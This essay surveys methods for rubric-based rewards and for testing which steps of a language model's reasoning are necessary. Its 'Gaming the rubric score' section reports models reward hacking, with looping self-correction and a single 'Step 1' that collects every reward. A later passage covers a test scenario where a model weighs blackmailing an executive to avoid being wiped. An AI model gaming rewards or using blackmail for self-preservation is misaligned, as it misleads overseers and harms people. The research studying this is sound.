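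### A more flexible judge

The judge can also treat the rubric as a guide. In a grading prompt from *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), the marking scheme is advisory, and the grader should not require the same order, lemmas or technique if the reasoning is sound. *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026) grades student work with both a strict checklist and a flexible rubric that credits uncommon methods, then keeps the higher score. On quizzes with many different valid solutions, this rule brought the scores closer to those of human graders.

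Flexible judging is also practical during reinforcement learning. *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur et al., 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write olympiad proofs, using GRPO with a rubric for each problem. If a proof uses a different valid method, the grading instructions tell the judge to map its steps to equivalent checkpoints. The judge was gpt-oss-20b, which AutoRubric also uses. In preliminary tests it did nearly as well as gpt-oss-120b, while the Qwen3 models tested could not apply the whole grading scheme reliably. The trained model scored 40% on a benchmark of olympiad proofs, far above other models of its size, although its training had several other ingredients.

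Flexible judging is harder because the judge must determine whether an unfamiliar argument is valid before giving credit. AutoRubric's judge would have to do this without access to the diagram. Although a strict checklist sometimes rejects sound solutions, a lenient judge sometimes accepts the plausible but unsound reasoning that checkpoints are supposed to discourage.

### Rewarding the uncommon route

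*Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does the opposite of AutoRubric by favouring correct attempts that differ from the rest. A judge model groups all the attempts at a problem by overall strategy, ignoring differences in wording or algebraic detail. The method then divides each attempt's ordinary advantage by $f^{\alpha}$, where $f$ is the number of attempts in its group and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1.

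For the four attempts at the sum, the judge would probably group the wrong attempt with the two correct ones that also add from left to right. With $\alpha=0.5$, those two correct attempts would each have an advantage of +0.33, the 9801 + 100 attempt would keep its +0.58, and the wrong attempt would have −1.00. This reverses AutoRubric's ranking of the correct attempts. If all four attempts were right, every ordinary advantage would be 0, so the method would not favour either route.

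Hu and colleagues measured how often a model solves a problem at least once in $k$ attempts, averaged over values of $k$ up to 256. On AIME competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.302 before training, 0.273 after ordinary GRPO, and 0.335 after training that gave extra weight to rare strategies. On medical cases, the advantage over GRPO was much smaller (0.690 compared with 0.686). It was generally clearest when the model had at least 32 attempts. AutoRubric improved ordinary accuracy and the agreement between traces and answers, so a model could plausibly benefit from common steps when it has one attempt and from rare ones when it has many.

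## Comparing correct solutions with failed ones

AutoRubric builds its checkpoints from correct traces and discards the failed ones. The failed traces require no extra sampling, and they help distinguish useful steps from habitual ones. If a step appears just as often in wrong attempts as in right ones, it does little to explain why the right ones succeeded.

Suppose a model makes sixteen attempts at a problem and gets eight right. Three steps recur in the correct traces:

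| Step | Correct traces with the step | Failed traces with the step | Correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the problem | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | cannot be computed |
| Calls the unknown *x* | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 0 |
| Lists the cases in a table | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0.63 |

The last two steps have the same recurrence, 88%, so the correct traces alone give no reason to prefer one to the other. The failed traces separate them at once. Let $a$ and $b$ be the numbers of correct and failed traces that contain a step, and $c$ and $d$ the numbers that lack it. The correlation is

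$$\phi=\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}.$$

For the table of cases, the formula gives (7 × 6 − 2 × 1)/√(9 × 7 × 8 × 8), or 0.63. Every trace restates the problem, so for that step $c+d$ is 0 and the formula divides by zero.

A correlation of 0.63 in sixteen traces is fairly good evidence that a step is associated with correct solutions. If an irrelevant step appeared in nine of the traces, it would be concentrated at least this strongly in the correct ones about 2% of the time. But a trace can have a hundred steps, and if a program tests fifty irrelevant ones, on average about one will show an association this strong by chance.

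### Subgoals and diverse density

Reinforcement learning researchers used failures in this way long before language models. In *Automatic Discovery of Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning Using Diverse Density*, McGovern and Barto (2001) wanted a program to find its own subgoals, meaning intermediate states worth learning to reach. They looked for "commonalities across multiple paths to a solution" and tried the method in gridworlds, which are simple mazes of squares. If the start and goal are in different rooms, every successful path goes through the doorway between the rooms, so the doorway is a natural subgoal.

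Their measure, diverse density, also counts the paths that failed. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of the field, gives it as a product with one factor for each path. If $q_i$ is the probability that path $i$ goes through state $s$, then

$$DD(s)=\prod_{i\text{ successful}}q_i\;\times\prod_{j\text{ failed}}(1-q_j).$$

A state $s$ scores highly if it probably lies on every successful path and on no failed path. Because the terms are multiplied, one exception can reduce the score to 0. For example, if a single failed path certainly went through the doorway, the doorway scores 0, even though nobody can reach the goal without it. The goal itself trivially gets a perfect score, because only successful paths reach it. A correct final answer would get a perfect score among reasoning traces for the same reason.

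One drawback, according to the survey, is that somebody has to sort the paths into successes and failures. Stolle and Precup avoided this in 2002 by looking for states that recur across many different tasks. Reasoning problems with known answers don't need this workaround, because the known answer already separates successes from failures. Recurrence across tasks would also be poor evidence that a step is necessary, since a habit like restating the question recurs in all of them.

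### RLCER and its correlation test

*Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (Sheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes RLCER, a training method that applies a correlation test to each criterion in its rubrics. One language model both solves problems and writes the rubrics, using a different prompt for each task. It makes eight attempts at a problem, then reads an attempt and writes 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria, each worth from −5 to +5 points. A separate, fixed model marks all the attempts against the criteria.

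Let $\mathbf{v}_k$ be the list of marks for criterion $k$ across the eight attempts, and $\mathbf{z}$ the list showing which attempts were right. RLCER keeps the criterion only if

$$\mathrm{corr}(\mathbf{v}_k,\mathbf{z})>0.2\quad\text{and}\quad\mathrm{std}(\mathbf{v}_k)>0.$$

The second condition excludes any criterion that all eight attempts meet or that none of them meets. In the sixteen-trace example, RLCER would drop the restatement and the *x* and keep the table of cases.

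An attempt receives +1 for a right answer or −1 for a wrong one, plus its score on the surviving criteria, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A right answer therefore always scores higher than a wrong one, however unusual the method. The rubric writer's reward is the share of its criteria that pass the test, plus a point for correct formatting, so it learns to write criteria that correlate with correct answers.

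The threshold of 0.2 is low for eight attempts. If four are correct and four are wrong, a criterion met by three of the correct attempts and two of the wrong ones has a correlation of 0.26 and passes. With the same split, a criterion unrelated to correctness that each attempt has an even chance of meeting will pass 36% of the time. The model writes new criteria throughout training, so some of these chance results may cancel out, but a single criterion that passes is weak evidence about any one step.

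Sheng and colleagues compared RLCER with answer-only training on three maths benchmarks and four sets of general science, engineering and medical questions. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 48.3% across the seven with RLCER and 46.9% with answer-only training. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the averages were 42.9% and 42.1%. RLCER did better on six of the seven with the larger model, but the gains were modest, and some differences were under one percentage point.

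Another experiment removed the reward for right answers and kept only the points for criteria. Accuracy still rose during training, while random points produced no improvement and some sudden drops. Sheng and colleagues take this as evidence that the criteria carry a useful signal, which seems right. But the signal still depends on the answers, because the correlation test uses them to decide which criteria count.

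When the researchers stopped rewarding the rubric writer for valid criteria, the average correlation stayed flat and the solver gradually learned to satisfy the criteria. With the reward, the correlation rose, the points became harder to earn, and final accuracy was higher.

Many of RLCER's criteria concern how the model reasons, such as whether it plans, checks its work and avoids digressions, rather than a particular step. In one example, the model had to count the years after 2013 and before 10000 that, like 2013, consist of four consecutive digits in some order. It answered 131, but the correct answer is 149. The rubric writer produced a criterion that takes off two points for listing cases by hand instead of using a formula for permutations. Sheng and colleagues present listing by hand as the cause of the mistake.

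The model's working suggests a different cause. For the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, it counted the five later years that begin with 2 but forgot the six that begin with 3. For 1, 2, 3 and 4, it again counted only the years that begin with 2 and missed twelve more. Those eighteen missed years account for the difference between 131 and 149. Listing by hand works if the list is complete. A criterion against it might still correlate with correct answers, because people and models do lose track when they list by hand, but it would penalise a sound method.

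### Writing rubrics from correct and flawed solutions

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, use failed solutions when writing the criteria, whereas RLCER uses them to filter criteria that a model has already written. They had GPT-5 solve each training problem several times, sorted the solutions by whether the answer was right, and gave both labelled groups back to GPT-5. It then wrote a short rubric for each problem with up to three kinds of item besides the final answer: key steps to reward, known mistakes to penalise, and clever touches that earn a bonus. The rubrics cover 16,560 problems, with an average of 4.6 key steps and 1.3 mistakes per problem.

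In one problem, $x+1/y=3$ and $y+1/x=4$, and the task is to find $xy+1/(xy)$. The key steps are to multiply the two equations, expand the product to $xy+2+1/(xy)=12$, and subtract 2 to get 10. The listed mistake is dropping the 2 in the expansion. The three steps could be taken from correct solutions, but the mistake could not, because no correct solution contains it.

The key steps still have the same weakness as AutoRubric's checkpoints. The instructions to GPT-5 describe them as steps on the standard solution path, so a solver who works out $x$ and $y$ separately would miss them. Failed solutions show which steps go wrong, but they give little evidence about which other routes would have worked.

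During training, a judge model decides whether an attempt meets each item and which numbered step the item belongs to. The program normalises each step's points against those for the same-numbered step in the other attempts, much as GRPO does with whole attempts, and then applies them only to the text of that step.

If every attempt earns the same points at a step, the step gets no credit. This has much the same effect as RLCER's requirement that scores on a criterion vary across attempts.

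An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 72.5% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 69.0% for an earlier method, Rubrics as Rewards, which gives one rubric score to the whole response. Answer-only training with the same general recipe reached 67.3%. Xie and colleagues also trained with one kind of item at a time, which gave 71.4% for key steps, 72.0% for mistakes and 70.9% for bonuses. The gaps are too small to rank the three, but a list of one or two known mistakes did about as well as a list of four or five key steps. Identifying mistakes may therefore be as useful for a training reward as identifying what correct solutions have in common.

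No one has published a comparison of these rubrics with ones that GPT-5 wrote from correct solutions only, so the benefit of including the flawed solutions remains unmeasured.

### Gaming the rubric score

Any rubric gives a model a target besides the right answer. Xie and colleagues tested for one symptom, endless self-correction, in 32 attempts at each of the 30 problems on the 2025 AIME. They classed an attempt as looping if it had more than twenty self-correction phrases, started its first step more than once, repeated its step headings, or duplicated over a tenth of its paragraphs.

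| Model | Attempts that loop | Self-correction phrases per attempt | Accuracy when looping | Accuracy otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.8% | 0.9 | 25.9% | 16.1% |
| One rubric score per response | 48.1% | 25.4 | 24.2% | 53.4% |
| Rubric scores per step | 26.5% | 14.8 | 42.5% | 52.8% |

After the model was trained with the earlier rubric reward, 48.1% of its attempts looped. In one of them, on a problem about seating eight people in sixteen chairs, it wrote 63 self-correction phrases over 33,378 characters and ran out of space before answering. Xie and colleagues call this reward hacking, because visible effort such as rechecking raises the rubric score and the model therefore produces more of it.

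The figures support part of that account. The untrained model looped even more often, so the rubric reward didn't create looping under the paper's definition. It does seem to have created the constant second-guessing, which rose from about one phrase per attempt to 25. Reinforcement learning without a rubric might also encourage self-correction, but the looping results don't include an answer-only model for comparison.

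The two rubric-trained models were trained with the same criteria and judge, so the fall from 48.1% to 26.5% must come from how the training used the scores. With one score for the whole response, a model that has missed a criterion can still meet it by going back and trying again. Xie and colleagues suggest that scoring each step separately lets the model commit to a step and move on.

Removing the comparison across attempts did more damage, lowering average accuracy from 72.5% to 56.8%, not far above the untrained model's 53.0%. Without the comparison, the model earned large rewards even for criteria that every attempt met, and it learned to put its entire solution into a single "Step 1" that collected all of these rewards.

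### Why good behaviour was harder to extract

Failures were also easier to describe than successes in *RISED* (Wang, Salekin and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training software agents in several environments at once, including a text-based household, an online shop and a database. The researchers needed a vocabulary of good and bad behaviours for comparing attempts. They first built it from attempts by a 3-billion-parameter model early in its training. Most of these failed, so the vocabulary covered mistakes much better than good behaviour. The researchers then added successful attempts by Claude Opus 4.6, a far stronger model.

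Even with successful attempts available, extracting good behaviours directly "proved difficult". The paper doesn't fully explain why, but its two sets of instructions suggest that bad behaviours are easier to identify than good ones. For a failed attempt, the extracting model lists each wrong behaviour, counts how often it happens and reports the most frequent. Repeating a command that has just failed, for example, is plainly wrong wherever it occurs. A successful attempt contains useful actions, harmless detours and routine moves, with nothing to indicate which are which. The paper also notes that an agent's task may have many successful solutions, which makes it hard to specify the desirable behaviours in advance.

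The remedy was to have the extracting model work backwards from the action that achieved the goal. The model identifies what that action required, finds the nearest earlier action that supplied it, and discards everything in between, repeating this until it reaches the beginning. If an agent puts a hot mug on a table, for example, the chain runs back through heating the mug and picking it up, and leaves out the cupboards the agent opened unnecessarily.

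This procedure resembles the backward search for landmarks in planning, and it removes habitual steps that counting shared steps would keep. But it shows at most that an action contributed to one success. It also lacks the planning program's removal test, so nothing checks the extracting model's output.

RISED uses the vocabulary to choose training examples and guide the agent, but leaves the reward to the environment. The researchers argue that a reward that omits a good behaviour either fails to encourage it or pushes the model in the wrong direction, while an incomplete description only makes two attempts look more alike than they are.

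### Steps that every attempt contains

AutoRubric's extracting model can keep a step that all the correct traces share. RLCER discards that step if the failed traces also share it, which suits a different purpose.

For a reward, it is safer to discard a criterion that every current attempt meets, because it cannot help rank them. The collapse into a single step shows what can happen when such criteria still earn credit. RLCER also avoids a problem that AutoRubric has when all eight attempts are correct. RLCER's correlation is then undefined, so no criterion passes and a sound but unusual solution is not penalized.

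When all attempts in a group succeed or all fail, RLCER rewards only the answer and gives no guidance about the reasoning. Such groups can be common. In RISED's training on agent tasks, 62.9% of groups had identical rewards, though the share will differ in other training sets.

Keeping a universal step makes more sense if the rubric will stay in use as the model changes. If the model later starts skipping a step it used to take every time, one of AutoRubric's fixed checkpoints can catch the omission. RLCER could also catch it, because the step would then vary between attempts, but only if the rubric writer proposed a criterion for it.

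For questions about necessity, the correlation test has a more basic flaw. A step that every valid solution needs should appear in all the correct traces, provided that they are sound and write the step down. Its correlation then depends entirely on the failures. With eight correct traces that all contain the step, and $b$ of eight failed ones that do, the formula reduces to

$$\phi=\sqrt{\frac{8-b}{8+b}}.$$

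The value is 1 if none of the eight failed traces contains the step, 0.58 if four do, 0.26 if seven do, and undefined if all eight do, even though the step is equally necessary in each case.

In the earlier question of which of 91 and 97 are prime, every valid solution has to establish that 91 is not prime. If the failed attempts also establish this and then go wrong on 97, this necessary step has no correlation with success. Failed attempts often contain many correct steps. Xie and colleagues had a judge mark the steps in 1,000 solutions by an 8-billion-parameter model, and the judge marked 49.9% of the steps in solutions with wrong answers as correct.

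If every attempt, correct or failed, includes a necessary step, correlating steps with correctness can't detect it. Looking for steps shared by correct solutions does find it, but can't distinguish it from a habit such as restating the question.

### Scoring agent states in MileGPO

A method can also use both kinds of evidence and add them up. MileGPO, which Qian, Wu and colleagues (2026) present in *MileGPO*, does this for agents in ALFWorld, a household simulated in text, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. A program can recognise when two attempts reach the same state, which avoids most of the trouble of matching sentences. The agent makes eight attempts at a task, and the program joins them into one map of states and moves. Each state $v$ that a successful attempt visited, other than the final one, gets a milestone score:

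$$S(v)=\max\bigl(p^+(v)-p^+,\,0\bigr)+m(v)+0.25\,C(v)$$

The first term is the difference between the success rate of attempts that visited the state, $p^+(v)$, and the success rate of all attempts, $p^+$. The second, coverage ($m(v)$), is the same as recurrence, the share of successful attempts that visited the state. The third, connectivity ($C(v)$), is the number of moves into and out of the state, relative to the best-connected state that a successful attempt visited.

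For the sixteen traces, the first two terms add up to about 1.15 for the table of cases (0.28 + 0.88), 1 for restating the problem (0 + 1), and 0.88 for calling the unknown *x* (0 + 0.88). Restating the problem, which is universal, therefore scores almost as high as the table of cases, which distinguishes success from failure, and it could score higher if its position were better connected. Coverage dominates the score, so MileGPO keeps the universal steps that RLCER would discard.

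A further stage adjusts the scores using more local evidence. It favours a state if the move into it shortened the distance to the goal, or if that move led to success more often than other moves from the same previous state. On ALFWorld, the program drops any candidate without evidence of progress. On WebShop, a candidate keeps its full score if at least half of the successful attempts visited it.

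Qian and colleagues removed these parts one after another. The first row below is their own run of GraphGPO, an earlier method that rewards an agent for getting closer to the goal and has no milestones:

| Method | ALFWorld, unfamiliar tasks | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GraphGPO | 91.5% | 74.8% |
| Milestones with equal weight | 89.7% | 73.8% |
| Milestones weighted by score | 90.9% | 77.2% |
| Weighted milestones with local evidence (MileGPO) | 94.6% | 78.6% |

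Treating all candidate milestones as equally important did slightly worse than using no milestones, so appearing in a successful attempt is evidently a poor reason to reward a state. Weighting the candidates helped mainly on WebShop, and the local evidence helped most on unfamiliar household tasks.

The comparison removes the whole weighting, so it can't show whether coverage, success rate or connectivity caused the improvement. The test results also seem to come from one trained model per method, which makes differences of a point or two uncertain.

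### Steps that mark an attempt already going well

Comparing correct traces with failed ones rules out some habits, but a step can correlate with success without contributing to it. Suppose a model substitutes its answer back into the problem only when the answer is a whole number, and whole-number answers are usually right. The check might then appear in seven of eight correct attempts and two of eight failed ones, the same 0.63 difference as for the table of cases. If the model never acts on the result of the check, preventing the check would not reduce accuracy. Rewarding it would teach the model to check other answers too, without improving accuracy.

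Problem difficulty can produce the same pattern. When Xie and colleagues checked 100 training attempts, correct attempts had completed 74.2% of the key steps and incorrect ones 24.7%, a correlation of 0.62. But these attempts covered different problems, and an easy problem makes both the steps and the answer more likely to be right. RLCER controls for difficulty by comparing only attempts at the same problem. Even then, early luck, such as happening to read the question correctly, can lead to both the step and the right answer.

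A correlation is also specific to a particular model at a particular time. In the looping results, the untrained model was right more often when it looped than when it didn't (25.9% against 16.1%). After training with one rubric score per response, it was right less than half as often when it looped as when it didn't. A criterion against looping would therefore have looked harmful before this training and valuable after it.

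MileGPO comes closest to a fair comparison when it scores moves from the same state against each other, because everything before that point is roughly equal. Even so, Qian and colleagues state that the resulting score "is not a causal-effect estimate". With only eight attempts in total, a branch may contain just one, and that attempt's result also depends on everything that happens after the move.

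One of Qian and colleagues' examples shows how this can mislead. Two attempts begin with the same request for a green shirt in a youth fit, size x-small, for under $40. One searches with the right price limit and eventually succeeds, while the other searches for shirts between $40 and $50 and fails. MileGPO's weighting gives the first search more credit. Qian and colleagues present this as a correction to GraphGPO, which rated the two searches equally.

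But both searches led to the same $16.99 shirt, and both agents then chose green and x-small. The successful agent also selected the youth fit, after several useless clicks, while the other bought the shirt without choosing a fit. The missing fit is the likelier reason for the failure, so the first search probably got credit for a choice made seven moves later.

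## Testing necessity by removing, replacing or resampling steps

Comparing correct traces with failed ones still shows only what a model happened to write. To find out whether a step is necessary, a researcher has to intervene on it by deleting it from a finished trace, replacing it and letting the model continue, or resampling the rest of the trace many times with and without it. These tests can give different results for the same step because they address different senses of "necessary".

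### Deleting steps from a finished trace

Chowdhury and Manocha look for the fewest steps of a finished trace that still lead the model to the same answer. For a problem $x$ and a trace $z$ of $T$ steps, let $z_S$ be the trace with only the steps in $S$, in their original order. Let $\hat y(x,z_S)$ be the answer the model gives after reading it. The *minimal core* is the smallest set of steps that preserves the answer:

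$$S^\star\in\arg\min_{S\subseteq\{1,\dots,T\}}|S|\quad\text{such that}\quad \hat y(x,z_S)=\hat y(x,z)$$

A trace of 30 steps has more than a billion subsets, so the search deletes one step at a time. It tries each single deletion, makes the least harmful one that preserves the answer, and repeats this until any further deletion would change the answer.

Across four models and six benchmarks, the traces averaged 9.9 steps. The search removed 46% of the steps, and the model's answer stayed the same in 86% of cases. (A search that accepts only harmless deletions should never change the answer, so the other 14% presumably reflects noise in the checks.) The search removed more steps on easy problems. GPT-5's traces for grade-school problems shrank from 9.8 steps to 3.8, while a 7-billion-parameter model's traces for AIME problems shrank from 10.2 to 6.7. When half of each trace was removed, the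 search preserved 79% of answers on four of the benchmarks, compared with 47% for random deletion.

These figures measure how much of the reasoning can be removed without changing the model's own answer, right or wrong. They don't show that nearly half of it was unnecessary for solving the problems, because the core of a failed trace may contain the mistake. The removable share also depends on whether the search removes sentences (51%) or paragraphs (33%).

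A deleted step can also look unnecessary because its result appears elsewhere in the trace. Suppose a trace for 99² + 99 + 1 contains the lines "99 × 100 = 9900" and "9900 + 1 = 9901". Deleting the first line leaves 9900 in the second, so the model will still answer 9901. Deleting a step and having the model answer immediately therefore tests whether the step is necessary in the written trace, but not what the model would have done if it had never reached 9900.

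### Why two copies of a step can both score near zero

Chowdhury and Manocha also score each step separately. Let $\ell$ be the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives its original answer. The *leave-one-out score* of step $t$ is the increase in $\ell$ when that step alone is missing:

$$\Delta_t=\ell(x,z_{\text{without }t})-\ell(x,z)$$

A high score means the deletion made the original answer much less likely. But a step the answer depends on can score low if the trace repeats it, as in the earlier example of a trace that explains the leading zero twice. Suppose the model answers 19 with probability 0.95 when both explanations are present, 0.94 when either one is deleted, and 0.05 when both are deleted. Each explanation then scores ln(0.95/0.94), or about 0.01, while deleting both would score ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9.

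The step-by-step search handles duplicates better. Once it has deleted one explanation, the other becomes necessary and stays in the core. Small differences in the scores determine which copy remains, so a trace can have several equally good cores. If a trace solves the problem by two complete methods, it may have two cores with almost nothing in common. A sentence's absence from one core is therefore weak evidence that its content is unnecessary, since another sentence in the core may serve the same purpose.

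If a model habitually states a key result and confirms it later, the result will recur in every correct trace but may score near zero for necessity in each of them.

In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) tested redundancy under stricter conditions. They used five open models and two sets of maths problems, and kept only problems where the model's trace reached the right answer but the model usually failed without a trace. They first removed any sentence that revealed the answer, then cut each trace at the point where the model could already answer. From the remainder, they deleted sentences one at a time as long as at least four of five sampled answers stayed correct. They also required the shortened text to be reasonably probable for the model, because text that only states the answer would otherwise pass.

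Deleting sentences in order of their measured influence on later text left 18% to 31% of the remainder on average, compared with 22% to 33% when the order was random. So even where a model needed to reason, it could usually answer from less than a third of the sentences it had written up to that point.

### Changing what a step states

A step may influence the model's answer even if the model could answer without it. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane tested for this influence by changing a step's content and predicting the new answer. Their puzzles are chains of two to six look-ups among made-up words, so changing one link implies a specific different answer. If the model gives that answer, the stated step is "load-bearing".

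Rewriting the text changed the 4-billion-parameter model's answers more often than altering its internal representation of the text did. The gap was about 20 percentage points on chains of two links and under 7 on chains of six, so rewriting the text overstated the role of the original computation most on the easiest puzzles. The internal test could not have reached 100%, because altering the representation of the fact in the prompt itself changed only 83% of answers. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the internal test succeeded 68.4% of the time with two links and 29.7% with six, so its answers depended less on its stated steps as the chains grew longer.

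Influence of this kind is weaker than necessity. If someone changes 9900 to 9800 in a trace, the model may well add 1 and answer 9801. That would show that the model uses the number when it is present, but not that it needs the number, because it could instead add 99 and 1 first and never compute 9900.

### The probability of necessity and sufficiency

*Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* gives a definition that covers both the original trace and the changed one. Let $S$ be a trace that reaches the correct answer $y$. Let $S'$ be the trace that results when something else takes the place of one step and the model rewrites everything after it. The *probability of necessity and sufficiency* (PNS) of that step is

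$$\mathrm{PNS}=P(A_S=y,\;A_{S'}\neq y),$$

the chance that the model answers correctly from the original trace and incorrectly from the changed one. If the original trace always leads to the correct answer, this simplifies to the failure rate after the change:

$$\mathrm{PNS}=1-P(A=y\mid \mathrm{do}(S'))$$

The paper uses this quantity to prune traces:

1. Check whether the trace reaches the right answer. If not, leave it alone.
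2. Starting with the first step, have a model write a different step in its place and continue to an answer. Do this $k$ times.
3. Have another model score each continuation, for its logic as well as its answer. Subtract the average score from 1 to estimate the PNS.
4. Keep the step if the estimate is above a chosen threshold, and otherwise drop it. Then go on to the next step.

Suppose the step under test is 9900, $k$ is 10 and the threshold is 0.5. If nine of the ten continuations are valid solutions, the estimate is 0.1 and the step is removed. If only two are valid, the estimate is 0.8 and the step stays. Because the model can find another way to a solution, this procedure tests whether the step is necessary for the model, at least from that point in the trace onward.

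The choice of replacement affects what the score means. The paper defines the replacement as an incorrect or corrupted version of the step, but its algorithm uses an alternative step that a model writes. A corrupted step can cause a solution to fail when it would have succeeded with the step simply removed, so a high score might only show that errors carry through to later steps. An alternative step better tests whether the model can do without the original.

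The alternative step also has to differ in meaning from the one removed. The paper's algorithm requires this, but the prompt in its "direct" version contains only the question and the preceding steps. Another version adds an instruction not to repeat the removed step's meaning. If the direct version sometimes restored the removed step, it would make steps look less necessary than they are. The results fit this explanation, although the difference is small. On grade-school problems, the direct version cut traces to 2.0 steps, and the version with the instruction cut them to 2.3.

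### Why the competition traces barely shrank

With Qwen-2.5-72B, a non-reasoning model, the direct version cut traces for GSM8K's grade-school problems from 8.1 steps to 2.0 without lowering accuracy. Traces for AIME competition problems went only from 12.5 steps to 12.3. It would be natural to conclude that solutions to hard problems contain hardly any unnecessary steps, but the results for other models suggest a different explanation:

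| Model that wrote the traces | GSM8K steps | AIME steps | AIME accuracy before pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 8.1 → 2.0 | 12.5 → 12.3 | 16.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.4 → 1.3 | 120.3 → 96.9 | 25.0% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 23.9 → 3.0 | 108.7 → 76.7 | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.7 → 3.2 | 157.8 → 68.3 | 79.2% |

(In the last two rows, a different model wrote the replacement steps.)

The algorithm prunes only traces that reach the right answer. Qwen-2.5-72B solved one in six AIME problems, so most of its traces were not eligible for pruning. The algorithm removed a larger share of steps from models that solved more AIME problems, ranging from 2% for the model that solved the fewest to 57% for the model that solved the most.

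If the averages include the untouched traces and these are about as long as the others, a rough correction gives a loss of around 10% of steps for the correct AIME traces in the first row and 70% to 80% in the other three. The first row would then be the exception, but it is based on very few correct traces. Solutions were still long even after large cuts, with DeepSeek-R1's AIME traces averaging 68 steps after pruning.

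### Resampling from a point in the trace

With resampling, the model writes the alternatives itself, which matters because a model may ignore text that it would not have produced. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern, into traces where a model was deciding whether to blackmail someone. Sentences written by hand or taken from other traces changed the outcome little. Sentences with the same meanings that the model had produced at that point had much larger effects. The pattern was less clear in maths, where the model ignored 32% of its own resampled sentences and 9% of the handwritten ones.

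Bogdan and colleagues use resampling to measure a sentence's *counterfactual importance*. They cut a trace just before sentence $S_i$ and draw 100 continuations, each of which begins with some new sentence $T_i$. They then cut the trace just after $S_i$ and draw 100 more. From the first set they keep only the continuations where $T_i$ differs in meaning from $S_i$, judging by the similarity of the two embeddings. The importance of $S_i$ is the distance between the two sets of final answers:

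$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[\,p(A'\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\bigr]$$

Here $A'$ is the final answer without the sentence and $A$ the final answer with it. The distance, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when the two distributions are the same. If each answer counts only as right or wrong, a sentence that raises accuracy from 40% to 80% has an importance of 0.38. A sentence that lowers accuracy from 80% to 40% has an importance of 0.33, so both helpful and harmful sentences can score high.

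In 20 traces from ten hard maths problems, sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had higher counterfactual importance than those that calculated something or recalled a fact. A second model gave similar results. But when the researchers stopped the model after each sentence and forced it to answer immediately, calculations shifted the answers most.

The two rankings are compatible. When the model is forced to answer immediately, it can use only the text so far, and a plan to convert 66666 to decimal helps little until the conversion is done. Resampling lets the model continue reasoning. Once it has decided to convert the number, it will usually do the multiplication even if the researchers cut the trace just before that line, so resampling the decision affects the outcome more than resampling the calculation.

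AutoRubric's prompt asks for specific numbers and equations, so its checkpoints favour the calculations that follow from a plan over the plan itself.

### Steps that come back

A model may need a calculation even if it has low counterfactual importance. The calculation may be overdetermined, so the model writes it again when the step is resampled. Bogdan and colleagues found that resampling usually reproduced calculations and restatements of the problem in similar words, but more often replaced plans and expressions of doubt with something different.

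The test is least precise for steps that the model usually restores. If 95 of 100 continuations restore a calculation, only five show what happens without it. If four of those five are correct, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 99%. Bogdan and colleagues warn about cases with fewer than ten usable continuations. Steps that appear in nearly every correct trace are often ones the model returns to from almost any starting point, so the steps that seem most essential because they recur are also the hardest to test this way.

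A step can also return later in the trace, after the model has begun with something else. Macar and colleagues measure this tendency as *resilience*. They remove a sentence, resample, and search the new text for a sentence with a similar meaning. If they find one, they remove it too and resample from there. A sentence's resilience is the number of rounds its content survives. They then calculate *counterfactual++ importance*, which uses the same distance as before but keeps only the continuations where the content never reappears:

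$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[\,p(A'\mid T_j\not\approx S_i\text{ for all }j\ge i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\bigr]$$

One test used the blackmail scenario, in which a model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to wipe the model. Some traces contain statements that read like motives, such as "My primary goal is survival". In four models, these statements disappeared after about one to four rounds, and their counterfactual++ importance was only 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that planned the threat had more effect. The simpler measure had given every kind of sentence a similar score, so accounting for content that reappears after removal changed the conclusion.

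However, the new measure has a selection problem. Suppose a model makes 100 new attempts at 99² + 99 + 1. In 85 it writes 9900 and gets the right answer, in five it computes 9801 + 100 and is also right, and in ten it misreads the sum as 9² + 9 + 1 and answers 91. Keeping only the attempts without 9900 leaves 15, of which five are right. Accuracy appears to fall from 90% to 33%, mainly because those 15 include all ten misreadings.

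Suppose instead that a program rejects each sentence containing 9900 as the model writes it, and draws another from the same point. If 80 of the 85 affected attempts find another way to the right answer, 85 of the 100 are right. 9900 then looks easy to replace, although it looked vital under the first method.

The filter that Bogdan and colleagues use is less exposed to this problem because it checks only the sentence immediately after the cut, and everything before that sentence is identical in every continuation. The counterfactual++ filter checks all the remaining text, so a misreading or a lucky idea anywhere in it can affect which continuations are kept. Macar and colleagues go back to the place where the content reappeared, which is closer to blocking the content than discarding whole attempts would be. But their measure still leaves out continuations where the content kept reappearing,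 and the model may have depended on it most in those.

### Judged importance and measured importance

All these tests take many samples, which would be unnecessary if a language model could identify the steps that matter by reading a trace. AutoRubric relies on a similar judgment when it has a larger model list the "necessary" steps. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) compared such judgments with measurements in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*.

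Their measure is the change in the model's prospects when it adds a step $a$ to the text so far, $s$:

$$A(s,a)=P(\text{same final answer}\mid s,a)-P(\text{same final answer}\mid s)$$

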